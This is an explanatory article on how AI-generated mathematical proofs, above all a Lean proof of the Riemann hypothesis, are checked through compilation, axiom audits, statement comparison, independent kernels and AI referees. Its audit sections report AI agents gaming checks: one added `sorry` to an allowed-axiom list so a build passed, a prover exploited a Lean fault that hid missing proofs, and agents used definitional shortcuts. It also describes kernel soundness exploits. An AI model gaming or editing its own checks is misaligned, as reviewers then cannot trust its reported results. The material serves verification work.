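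The main theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis. In ordinary notation, the theorem is that if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ a value at 1, where the usual zeta function is undefined. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described this formal statement in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof. Four further theorems include the corresponding result for all Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

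Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks on the day of the release. The results below come from that evening's 22:05 UTC version, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of Anthropic, where Alpöge works, so a sceptic would want somebody else to repeat them. Sutherland posted the files and commands needed to do so.

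### Isolating and compiling the code

Compiling a Lean file runs its author's code, since tactics are programs and a file can contain other programs too. Before Kevin Buzzard examined Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Buzzard points out on Xena that AI-generated code could, in theory, delete all of a reader's files.

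The Fermat project also shows how much computing power compilation can take. The proof follows the argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. If positive whole numbers satisfied aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p of at least 5, one could use them to build an unusual cubic equation, the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet would then give a modular form of a type so restricted that none exists, so the original numbers cannot exist either.

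Claude agents built the formal version in parallel on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, developed with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Prove2Me organizes a project as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, so one agent can prove a theorem from results that other agents are still proving. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones. The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The version that Anthropic checked in August contained 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib. About 2.5 million of those lines were automatically generated boilerplate.

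When Buzzard tried to compile the proof, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that no verdict was possible until the code compiled, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, on which it compiled successfully. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Buzzard confirms that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Anthropic also reports that the proof passed comparator and nanoda, two external tools used in the next steps of the procedure. Relying on the organization under review for a computer is awkward for a reviewer, but few mathematicians have access to one that large.

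For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files, called modules in Lean, without an error. Sutherland also compared the compiled copy of Mathlib and the packages it depends on (8,700 files) with the official versions and found them identical byte for byte. This rules out an altered Mathlib in which the zeta function was defined differently.

A project can compile without proving what it was meant to prove. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness, from Rocq into Lean. The whole project seemed to compile, but the first full audit found that the main file imported none of the translated modules, so Lean had compiled only that one file. The audit also found 1,091 propositions that the translation had reduced to `True`, which has a one-word proof. Counting the modules that Lean compiled, as Sutherland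 did, is therefore a useful check in a large project.

### Auditing the axioms

A Lean file compiles even if it contains `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished theorems from real Lean projects, therefore also requires a submission to reduce the number of `sorry`s by exactly one and leave the goals of all the others unchanged. Otherwise a system could fill one gap by opening another, or by making some other goal easier.

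A Lean proof can compile, with no `sorry` in its text, and still be incomplete. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested small prover models on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from an American undergraduate competition, with up to 128 attempts at each problem. With the paper's search method, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appeared to solve 44. All 44 proofs compiled, and a scan for `sorry` found nothing. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on each proof and found that 19 depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands for a missing proof. A known fault in Lean had allowed a tactic to leave a gap without the usual warning, and the model's developers had already reported that the model exploited this fault.

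That left 25 solved problems and dropped the model below Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which had solved 36 with the same method and number of attempts. None of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's proofs had this defect. The 43 per cent share of bad proofs applies to one model on one benchmark. Vamshi and Yang audited every compiled proof from three models on four benchmarks and found no other cases.

An audit is only useful if the system under test cannot change it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large AI formalization in quantum computing theory whose build was set to fail if a theorem used an axiom outside an expected list. During one repair session, an agent added `sorry` to the list so that the failing check would pass. Another audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the team restored the list and proved the missing lemma. This is the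 only such case in the project's records, but it is a good reason to keep the list where the agent cannot edit it.

Sutherland's audit of the Riemann proof found that all five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Its search of all the code found 15 axioms, all declared in Lean's core files and none in the proof or Mathlib.

Some assumptions never appear in an axiom audit. An author who cannot prove a lemma can add it to the theorem as a condition, which turns "Q is true" into "if P, then Q". As the team behind the quantum formalization points out, this adds nothing to the list of axioms. A definition can also make a theorem trivially true. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of AI agents whose work included 71 Lean tasks, 34 of which passed because of a shortcut in a definition. Someone has to read the statement to catch these cases.

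### Comparing the theorem with a separate statement

Comparator, a tool for this step, takes two files. The challenge file contains the intended statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and ideally somebody other than the prover writes it. The other file contains the proposed solution. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a short settings file lists the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms, and can also turn on a second kernel.

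Comparator checks that the theorem in the solution, and the definitions behind it, match those in the challenge. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. An added condition or an altered definition would show up as a mismatch, so a person needs to read only the challenge.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the challenge contained the five statements and imported only Mathlib. Sutherland checked that its exported form was identical to a copy from a separate public project by comparing the two files' hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. A second tool, the comparison mode of a checker named con-leche, confirmed that all five theorems matched. The challenge consists of 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms), while the full proof has 1,468,418. So the meaning of the theorems depends on at most about 3.5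 per cent of the declarations, all of which come from Lean and Mathlib.

As a further test of the formal statement, Sutherland tried to use the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to Head Topics.

### Exporting and re-checking the proof

Up to this point, the author's code has run inside the same program as the kernel and could in principle interfere with it. Exporting removes this risk. The tool lean4export writes every definition, statement and completed proof as plain data, which other programs can read without running the author's code. The Riemann proof takes 61.6 GB in this form, or 7.7 GB compressed.

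Independent checkers then go through the data from the beginning. The table shows the status of Sutherland's checks on the evening of 20 November. The checkers in the first and fourth rows read Lean's compiled files instead of the export.

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| leanchecker, which sends compiled files through Lean's kernel again | Passed all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda, a separate kernel in the language Rust | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
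| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, built for Lean 4.33.1 | Passed all modules, five of them on a second run |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined |
| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not read the files |
| Lean's own kernel on the export, in two versions | Still running |
| comparator from start to finish | Still running |

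None of the incomplete results is a rejection. The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so they stopped and reported this, as a checker should. The newer con-leche supports such definitions and accepted everything. Sutherland had compiled with Lean 4.33, and the copy of lean4lean supplied with Lean 4.36.0 could not read that version's core library, so it never reached the proof.

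The five modules that needed a second run contained calculations long enough to reach Lean4lean's step limit, which prevents it from running forever. Sutherland raised the limit, which does not loosen the checker's rules, and the modules passed.

The unfinished checks were slow because Lean's own kernel uses only one thread. Nanoda's run took at most 80 × 27.7 minutes of computing time, or about 37 hours. If Lean's kernel needs a similar amount of work, it would take about a day and a half. In one run, the proof had already passed Comparator's comparison of the statements and its axiom check, but the kernel checks had not finished.

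Anyone repeating the checks can skip compilation and start from the posted export. Sutherland estimates that this takes about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space, or 50 GB of memory with con-leche alone. That is too much for a laptop, but many university departments could manage it.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

A soundness bug is an error that lets a proof checker accept an invalid proof. People usually demonstrate one by proving `False`, a statement that should have no proof and that implies every other statement. Lean had very few such bugs for years, but in the summer of 2026 people found several, often with the help of AI.

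Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same program as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator users.

A more serious bug came to light a few days later. According to the Collatz conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the bug in a post-mortem, which skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. The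 kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. This was a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

This bug also worked through comparator, because the faulty definition survived the export and Lean's kernel made the same mistake when it read the definition back. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms this and notes that nanoda did not have the bug. However, the false disproof had also passed an older version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report.

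De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each checker, and advises users to keep both checkers up to date. The advice is reasonable, but the proof did get past two independently written programs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

The developers fixed more soundness bugs in August. Like an earlier bug, one of them, documented in Lean Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, caused the same error when Lean's kernel re-read an export, while checkers that implemented that part independently rejected the file. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a few lines of nonsense that received check marks as a proof of the theorem. The underlying bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

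Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with Lean 4.33.1. Compiling cleanly and passing the same kernel a second time could not have ruled out an exploit of that bug, so the results from nanoda and con-leche are stronger evidence. Lean4lean is less independent than its name suggests because its code derives directly from Lean's kernel. Lean Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the same bugs, and it did share the one from the Collatz case.

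There is little sign that AI systems attack the kernel unprompted. Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. The DeepSeek prover is arguably an exception, but the fault it used only hid a warning, and the kernel still recorded that a proof was missing. The agent that edited a list of axioms and the agents that took shortcuts in definitions also bypassed the kernel. On this evidence, a reader of an AI-generated proof is more likely to find a problem at the third or fourth step than at the sixth.

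### Independent checkers and verified checkers

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for having several kernels. Different people wrote them in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. After the summer's bugs, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more kernels. By December, a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena had 36.

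The argument works well for accidental errors. It is weaker when someone is looking for bugs, because they can find one in each checker and combine them. Adding checkers makes this harder but never impossible. It also doesn't protect against a flaw in Lean's logic itself, since every checker that implements the rules correctly would reproduce the flaw.

A verified checker meets both concerns. It comes with a formal proof that it will never accept a proof of a false statement, whatever file it reads. Breitner arrived at con-leche after a different attempt, begun at the end of July, which he calls a "verifying" checker. It was a modified version of nanoda that justified each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The idea is to represent everything in Lean by a set. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so whenever the checker decided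 that an object e had type t, it also had to prove

[e] ∈ [t],

where [e] and [t] are the sets that represent them. If `False` is represented by the empty set, nothing can belong to it, and so no proof of `False` can get through.

Breitner's first checker could check a large part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical, because it had to produce these justifications again for every proof it read. With a verified checker, the author proves once that the program's methods are sound, and the program then only has to check proofs. Con-leche needed less than a tenth of nanoda's computing time on the Riemann proof, assuming all the threads were busy throughout.

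The guarantee applies only to proofs the checker accepts, so a verified checker may still fail to accept a valid proof, as the older con-leche did. Lean4lean does not yet have a published guarantee of this kind, although Mario Carneiro has worked on one for years. In early December, Breitner had heard that AI had completed the missing theory.

### The statement of 21 November

The day after Alpöge's release, the people who develop Lean and Mathlib certified the result. They wrote in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that they have "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They worked through four questions Buzzard had posed on Xena the week before: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

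Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file, which is evidence that Sutherland's record could not provide. A hardware fault or a tampered machine might spoil one person's result, but it is very unlikely to produce the same file on dozens of computers. This also largely resolves the concern about checks that one person had run with an Anthropic product.

The statement lists Lean's official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export, but Sutherland's log from the evening before showed the kernel still running and the supplied con-ron declining. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Sutherland's update of 22 November still listed the kernel's run on the export and the complete comparator run as unfinished. Other people may have finished sooner on faster machines, and con-ron may have received the same improvement as con-leche.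 The discrepancy hardly affects the verdict, because Nanoda and the newer con-leche had already accepted the whole export, and Lean's kernel had passed every module in its compiled form.

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, along with the version for Dirichlet L-functions. Neither the proof nor the code covers broader families of L-functions. The communities left mathematicians the separate task of understanding why the argument works.

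### What a reader still has to trust

Even when every check passes, some things remain that the procedure cannot test.

One is whether the challenge means what mathematicians intend, which a person has to judge.

The export tool, lean4export, is another possible source of error. If it garbled a proof, a checker would almost certainly reject the result, and if it turned an invalid proof into a valid one, the exported theorem would still be true. The main danger is an error that changes the statement in both the challenge and the solution, so that the two still match each other but no longer have the same meaning as the source code. A second, independently written export tool would help rule this out.

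Using a verified checker means trusting the proof that the program is correct, and whatever checked that proof, instead of trusting the program directly. Lean's compiler has to compile con-leche, and a compiler error could make the running program differ from the one that Breitner proved correct. Faults in the operating system or hardware could also affect the result, although repeating the check on other machines reduces that risk. Running con-leche alongside nanoda is therefore sensible, since nanoda is written in Rust and does not depend on Lean's compiler.

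Finally, the guarantee depends on set theory being free of contradictions. Lean's logic is roughly as strong as standard set theory with some very large infinite sets added. Mathematicians cannot prove that such a system is consistent without assuming something stronger, but few of them worry about this, and the same was true of proofs on paper.

Some people expect the procedure to fail before long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announces a wager on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass comparator and mislead experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. Either a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean would count. The Riemann proof left little room for a misstatement, because its theorem uses only definitions that were already in Mathlib. A result that needs thousands of lines of new definitions, such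 as the classification of finite simple groups, leaves much more room.

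## Checking a proof that has no formal version

Most human-written papers have no Lean version, and neither did more than half of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release. To check such a result, somebody has to recompute whatever a computer can recompute and read the rest.

### Results that a calculation can settle

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Here is one of order 4:

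```
+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +
```

The Hadamard conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order divisible by 4. The smallest order in doubt was 668 until August 2026, when Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, announced matrices of order 668 and of the eleven other missing orders below 2000 (Shurui Liu, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). A program can check the order-668 matrix in a moment by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

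According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map in several variables has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a non-zero constant. This is true in one variable, where a polynomial whose derivative is a non-zero constant has the form ax + b, which is easy to invert. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three complex variables, found with Claude Fable 5. A reader can confirm it by expanding the determinant to see that it is constant, and checking that the map sends two different points to the same place. Within a day, others had also verified it in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case, which interests experts most, is still open.

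Few results are this easy to check. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, and even a counterexample can need a long proof, as OpenAI's groups for Connes's conjecture did. Calculation also cannot settle a claim about infinitely many cases. ChatGPT helped to develop the proofs in *A proof of the Theta conjecture* (2026), which reports that a computer confirmed the main identities for small n. This check would probably have exposed a wrong formula, but only the proof can establish the identities for larger n.

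### Why fluent prose misleads

Terence Tao remarks in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to be bad mathematical writers too, and emphasized the wrong things. This helped referees, because a muddled passage often showed where the author had not understood something. AI has "broken that signal", in Tao's words, so referees can no longer use the prose to find the passages that need closer reading.

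Good presentation could hide errors even before AI. In 1993, Andrew Wiles ended a series of lectures by announcing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the audience applauded. A referee later found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair.

Even experts who check every step can miss errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, re-examined 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems that mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise had already marked step by step. The mathematicians had approved every step of 42 solutions, but five of those were wrong, as another human expert confirmed. One cited a theorem that does not exist, one used an upper bound as though it were the exact value, and one argued in a circle. A fourth left out half of the proof, which takes a full page in the official solution, and the fifth relied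 on a lemma too strong to be true.

Research papers contain the same kinds of error, along with wrong signs and standard facts that the author misremembers or applies too widely. People make these mistakes too. *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height*, a 2026 paper on a conjecture in topology, had a gap in its author's original proof where the argument passed from infinitely many pieces of data to finitely many. According to the paper's statement on AI use, ChatGPT found the gap and suggested a repair, which the author then checked and rewrote.

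### How to read an AI-written proof

The prose doesn't show where a proof might be wrong, so a reader needs another way to decide where to look first. A paper on Kac's walk is a good example to follow because its author stated what had and had not been checked.

Kac's walk produces a random rotation in n dimensions. Each step picks two of the n coordinate axes at random and rotates by a random angle in the plane they span. The combined rotation needs at least N = n(n − 1)/2 steps to get close to uniformly random, because describing a rotation takes N numbers and each step supplies only one random angle. Natesh Pillai and Aaron Smith showed earlier in 2026 that some multiple of n² log n steps is enough. Tianle Liu's *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) removes the logarithm, so the lower and upper bounds now match up to a constant. The lower bound takes a few lines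 to prove, while the main estimates behind the upper bound fill about eighty pages. Liu developed the proof in about three days with OpenAI's Codex, then spent about a day on repairs and checks.

Checking starts with mapping which results depend on which. Liu's paper includes such a map. An algebraic identity, proved in twenty cases, leads to an estimate for groups of terms, called packets in the paper. That estimate and two other ingredients give a bound on certain derivatives, and the theorem follows from this bound. An error in the derivative bound would therefore invalidate the whole proof, whereas an error in a side remark would not affect it.

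Such a map may have to extend beyond one manuscript. The October release includes a 62-page claimed proof by OpenAI's model that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a famous variant of Hilbert's tenth problem. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other new manuscripts in the release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by 10 October. A referee who read only the 62 pages could approve every line and still not know whether the theorem was true.

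Next, the reader should try to break the key lemma, beginning with small cases. The false lemma that Nie and colleagues found shows how quickly this can work. The problem was about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. According to the AI's solution, every cut must then run all the way across the large rectangle, leaving parallel strips. One counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut in half vertically. The vertical cut ends at the centre of the square, which is a corner of the two lower pieces but only the midpoint of the upper piece's bottom edge. No three pieces share a corner, yet the pieces are not parallel strips. The rest of the solution counted moves along those strips, so it failed as well.

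Liu used AI agents to search for counterexamples to intermediate lemmas in the same way, and removed several strengthened claims that turned out to be false.

A checker can recompute any finite part of the argument exactly, as Liu did for some of the algebra. A separate program or data from other people is best for this, because code written by the model that wrote the proof may contain the same mistake.

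The reader also has to look up every citation to check that the theorem exists, that it is stated correctly, and that its conditions hold where the proof uses it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, did this for five AI-generated results about Banach spaces, which are infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. They also compared each claim with the original problem and rewrote the arguments, correcting minor mistakes. Rewriting is also a useful check, because a missing reason is hard to miss when restating a step clearly. In the paper on Kac's walk, two essential ingredients come from other 2026 papers, so its theorem is established only if those ingredients are correct.

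If one step is still doubtful, it may be worth formalizing that step alone. Acuaviva and Acuaviva mention a paper that formalized only a combinatorial identity in Lean. This takes far less work than formalizing a whole paper and removes doubt where it is greatest. If a Lean proof already exists, a later author can rely on it instead of the prose. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) does this with one of OpenAI's manuscripts. The paper reuses parts of OpenAI's Lean code unchanged, then checks the final list of fields against data published by others.

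None of this replaces a full reading. Tianle Liu reviewed the statements, the sources, the overall structure and the main reductions, and a collaborator ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5. But as of 29 August, the paper's date, nobody had finished checking the long technical derivations line by line. Liu therefore calls it a preliminary proof report and treats agreement among AI systems as a reason to check further, not as proof. More authors should be this explicit. The theorem may well be right, but anyone who wants to build on it can see that the eighty pages of estimates still need a full check.

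### Withdrawals and repairs after the October release

Shurui Liu notes that within days of releasing its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Those seventeen are about 2.4 per cent of the release, but that percentage is not an error rate, because few specialists can referee a long paper in four days and OpenAI had not verified about half of the manuscripts when it published them. The number withdrawn or revised could only grow as more people read them.

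The repairs are less alarming than the withdrawals. Leech and colleagues call the need for repairs normal in research mathematics, and most mathematicians would probably agree. The important question is whether the theorem still holds, and OpenAI evidently thought it did in the fourteen revised manuscripts.

### What OSVerify found

Fan Nie, Haotian Ye and colleagues at Stanford built OSVerify, an AI referee that works in two stages. First, a language model reads the whole proof, then each of two parts, then smaller parts of those, and lists every possible error. The model then judges each one separately as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. In the main tests, it judged every suspected error 16 times, and OSVerify rejected a proof if the model rated any one error as serious in enough of those judgements. The design relies on the idea that confirming an error somebody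 has pointed out is easier than finding it in a long text.

Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. It found a non-trivial mistake in every one. Human experts, whom the paper does not name, confirmed that the mistakes were real. All eleven main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. The developers had picked prominent papers, so the result can't be extended to the whole October release, but it suggests that an AI-written paper is likely to need corrections even when its main conclusion is correct.

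The errors were more damaging in a proof of Joel Kamnitzer's conjecture that two bases of the same algebra, which come from different geometric constructions, are equal. Q. Tang wrote the proof with AI assistance. According to Shurui Liu, GPT-6 Pro drafted the argument and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke it again. Liu doesn't name anyone who confirmed the two errors. Tang has since posted a manuscript on the preprint site Hexagon, but Liu mentions no outside expert approving it, so the conjecture is better regarded as unproved for now.

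The third case is the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. An elliptic curve is given by a cubic equation such as y² = x³ − 2. If its coefficients are rational numbers, another curve, called a modular curve, maps onto it. Each curve has a natural differential, an expression that can be integrated, and the map relates the two differentials by a constant c. More than fifty years ago, Yuri Manin conjectured that c is always 1 or −1 for the simplest such map.

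*On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Shurui Liu and Ping Nie, 2026) gives an unusually frank history of its proof. (Liu also worked on OSVerify.) On 3 October Nie, who had not studied number theory, asked ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to prove the conjecture. The models produced a claimed proof, but the three authors saw that it showed only that the Manin constant c divides the degree of the map, which is much weaker. After many more prompts, the models produced proofs of the full conjecture.

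Zhuoni Chi then ran twelve separate checks of the draft, using Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none found a mistake. Shurui Liu ran OSVerify on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found one. The draft claimed that a certain power series has fractions as coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system that contains the fractions and much else. This is too strong, because the curve's own coefficients need not be fractions. The mistake affected three places, and OSVerify suggested a fix. A further run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing else.

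The three authors confirmed this error themselves and take responsibility for the corrected proof. They thank the number theorists Richard Taylor and Brian Conrad for suggestions on the manuscript, but do not say that either refereed it. The argument has extra support for c = 2, the hardest value to exclude, because the paper gives two different proofs that it cannot occur.

OSVerify also passed an AI system's proofs of three conjectures related to the Langlands programme, which links number theory with geometry and symmetry. Human experts later confirmed the proofs.

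### How far to trust an AI referee

The twelve AI checks of the Manin proof all missed its error, even though they used models from two companies. This shows how misleading agreement among AI systems can be. If each check had an independent one-in-two chance of finding the error, all twelve would miss it about once in 4,000 times. It is much more likely that each had only a small chance of finding it, or that the checks tended to miss the same errors. In either case, twelve approvals were little better evidence than one that the proof was correct.

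Nie and colleagues saw the same effect in a controlled test. They had a fairly weak model vote repeatedly on 94 solutions to research-level problems, 35 known to be correct and 59 known to be wrong. They set the rejection rule so that at most 5 per cent of the correct solutions would fail. The model caught 35.6 per cent of the wrong solutions with 16 votes on each, and the same share with 64. More votes measure the model's average verdict more precisely, but that doesn't help when the verdict is wrong. OSVerify, using the same model, caught 58 per cent of the wrong solutions.

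That still leaves more than two in five undetected. Stronger models should do better, and the three cases above suggest that they do. But the developers selected those cases, and Shurui Liu helped build OSVerify, co-wrote the Manin paper and is the source for the story about Kamnitzer's conjecture. These accounts don't mention anyone outside this group testing OSVerify, and a list of its successes doesn't show how often it misses an error.

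AI referees have improved. In 2025, the best model in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* found 21.1 per cent of the known serious errors in a set of published papers. Only 6.1 per cent of its complaints matched one of those errors, so an expert would have had to read about 16 complaints for each match. Later that year, *To Err Is Human* used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published papers about AI. Experts examined 316 of its complaints and upheld 263, or 83 per cent. The 6.1 and 83 per cent figures aren't directly comparable, because the second study counted any objective mistake, however small, and covered papers on machine learning instead of mathematics. Still, about five complaints were right for every one that was wrong, which gives a reader good reason to go through the list.

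Human and AI referees also tend to notice different things. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* cites a survey of reviewers and conference chairs in which 46.6 per cent agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 per cent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The AI was good at finding technical errors and reading thoroughly, but it exaggerated minor issues, misread details and lacked an overall view of the paper.

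False alarms are expensive because somebody has to answer them. A model can list thirty objections to a proof in an hour, and it may take a specialist a week to show that all thirty are mistaken. An automatic filter can do worse damage by rejecting a correct proof that nobody then reads. Nie and colleagues put both costs into one formula. Suppose that a share p of the submitted proofs is correct, and that the filter rejects a share r of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones. For every correct proof that gets through, experts then have to read

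1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

proofs in total. If one submission in twenty is correct and there is no filter, they read 20. With f at 5 per cent, a filter that uses the voting method above reduces this to about 14, and OSVerify reduces it to about 9. In exchange, one correct proof in twenty is lost.

Requiring a filter to keep every correct solution can make it useless. On a set of university competition problems, OSVerify with the same weak model could meet this requirement only by accepting every solution. After extra training, it could keep every correct solution and still reject 86 per cent of the wrong ones. These figures are slightly optimistic because the team chose the cut-off for rejection after seeing the results. When they used other problems to set the cut-off in advance, the version without extra training rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones, which is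 still a good result.

### Submissions that nobody has vouched for

The shortage of readers is easy to see at the Erdős problems database, an online catalogue of questions that Paul Erdős posed. Many of the questions are short, and anyone with access to a language model can try one and submit the answer. Tao's public wiki tracks AI contributions. In January 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems, and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, formalized them in Lean. Experts don't need to check the steps of a Lean proof, but someone who knows the area has to read all of a submission written in prose. Until then, the submission stays in a backlog of claims that no expert has confirmed.

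A problem in this backlog doesn't count as solved yet, however confident the write-up is. Counting it as a failure would be just as misleading, because nobody has read the proof.

The mathematician Henry Cohn, whom Nie and colleagues cite, warned in September that people who produce AI solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift that work onto everyone else. The warning seems fair, particularly since a first check now takes few resources. Shurui Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper and uses less than a tenth of a subscriber's weekly allowance. A submitter who runs such a check and publishes its report with the proof leaves the expert with fewer errors to find.

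## Establishing what is new and where the ideas came from

A proof can pass every check described so far and still contain nothing new. That leaves three separate questions: whether the theorem was already known, whether the method was already known, and whether the AI system drew on somebody's unpublished work.

If an earlier paper states or implies the theorem, the theorem is not new. Failing to find such a paper does not fully establish that the theorem is new, since the paper may be obscure or use different terms. To judge whether the method is new, a specialist has to compare the proof's decisive steps with earlier work, and often finds that only some are new. Neither the search nor the comparison can show whether the system learned from a private draft. That requires the developer's records of what went into training and what the system could read while it worked.

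### Problems that were only listed as open

In October 2025 Mark Sellke of OpenAI reported that he and a colleague had run thousands of GPT-5 queries and found solutions to ten problems listed as open in the Erdős problems database. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the database, called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found published papers in which people had already solved the problems.

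Bloom explained that "open" in the database meant only that he did not know of a solution. The problems come from many areas of mathematics, and nobody has read all the relevant papers. A model credited with solving an open problem may therefore have found an existing solution in the literature. GPT-5's search was useful because it corrected ten entries, but it was no evidence that the model could find new proofs.

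The database now includes a warning that a problem's status reflects the database owner's knowledge, and a request to search the literature before spending much effort on the problem. Readers post references and proofs in a comment thread under each problem. Terence Tao's wiki of AI contributions lists literature searches separately from proofs. It also separates proofs with no known earlier counterpart from those for which someone later found one, so an entry can move from one group to the other.

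In January 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro produced what seemed to be the first proof answering a question of Erdős. The question concerns an infinite list of whole numbers. Choose a remainder for each number, and call an integer covered if it leaves the chosen remainder when divided by at least one number in the list. Erdős asked whether, if almost every integer is covered for every choice of remainders, some finite part of the list covers all but a tiny share of the integers, whatever the remainders. A reader of the database then noticed that two old theorems give the answer almost at once. C. A. Rogers proved that a finite list covers the fewest integers when every remainder is 0, so only that case needs an argument. Harold Davenport and Erdős proved the result needed for that case in 1936.

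Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports a similar case, in which a proof from the company Axiom Math turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result. The eleven mathematicians behind First Proof, a test held in February 2026, guarded against this by taking questions from their own research and keeping the answers encrypted until the deadline.

### How to search for earlier work

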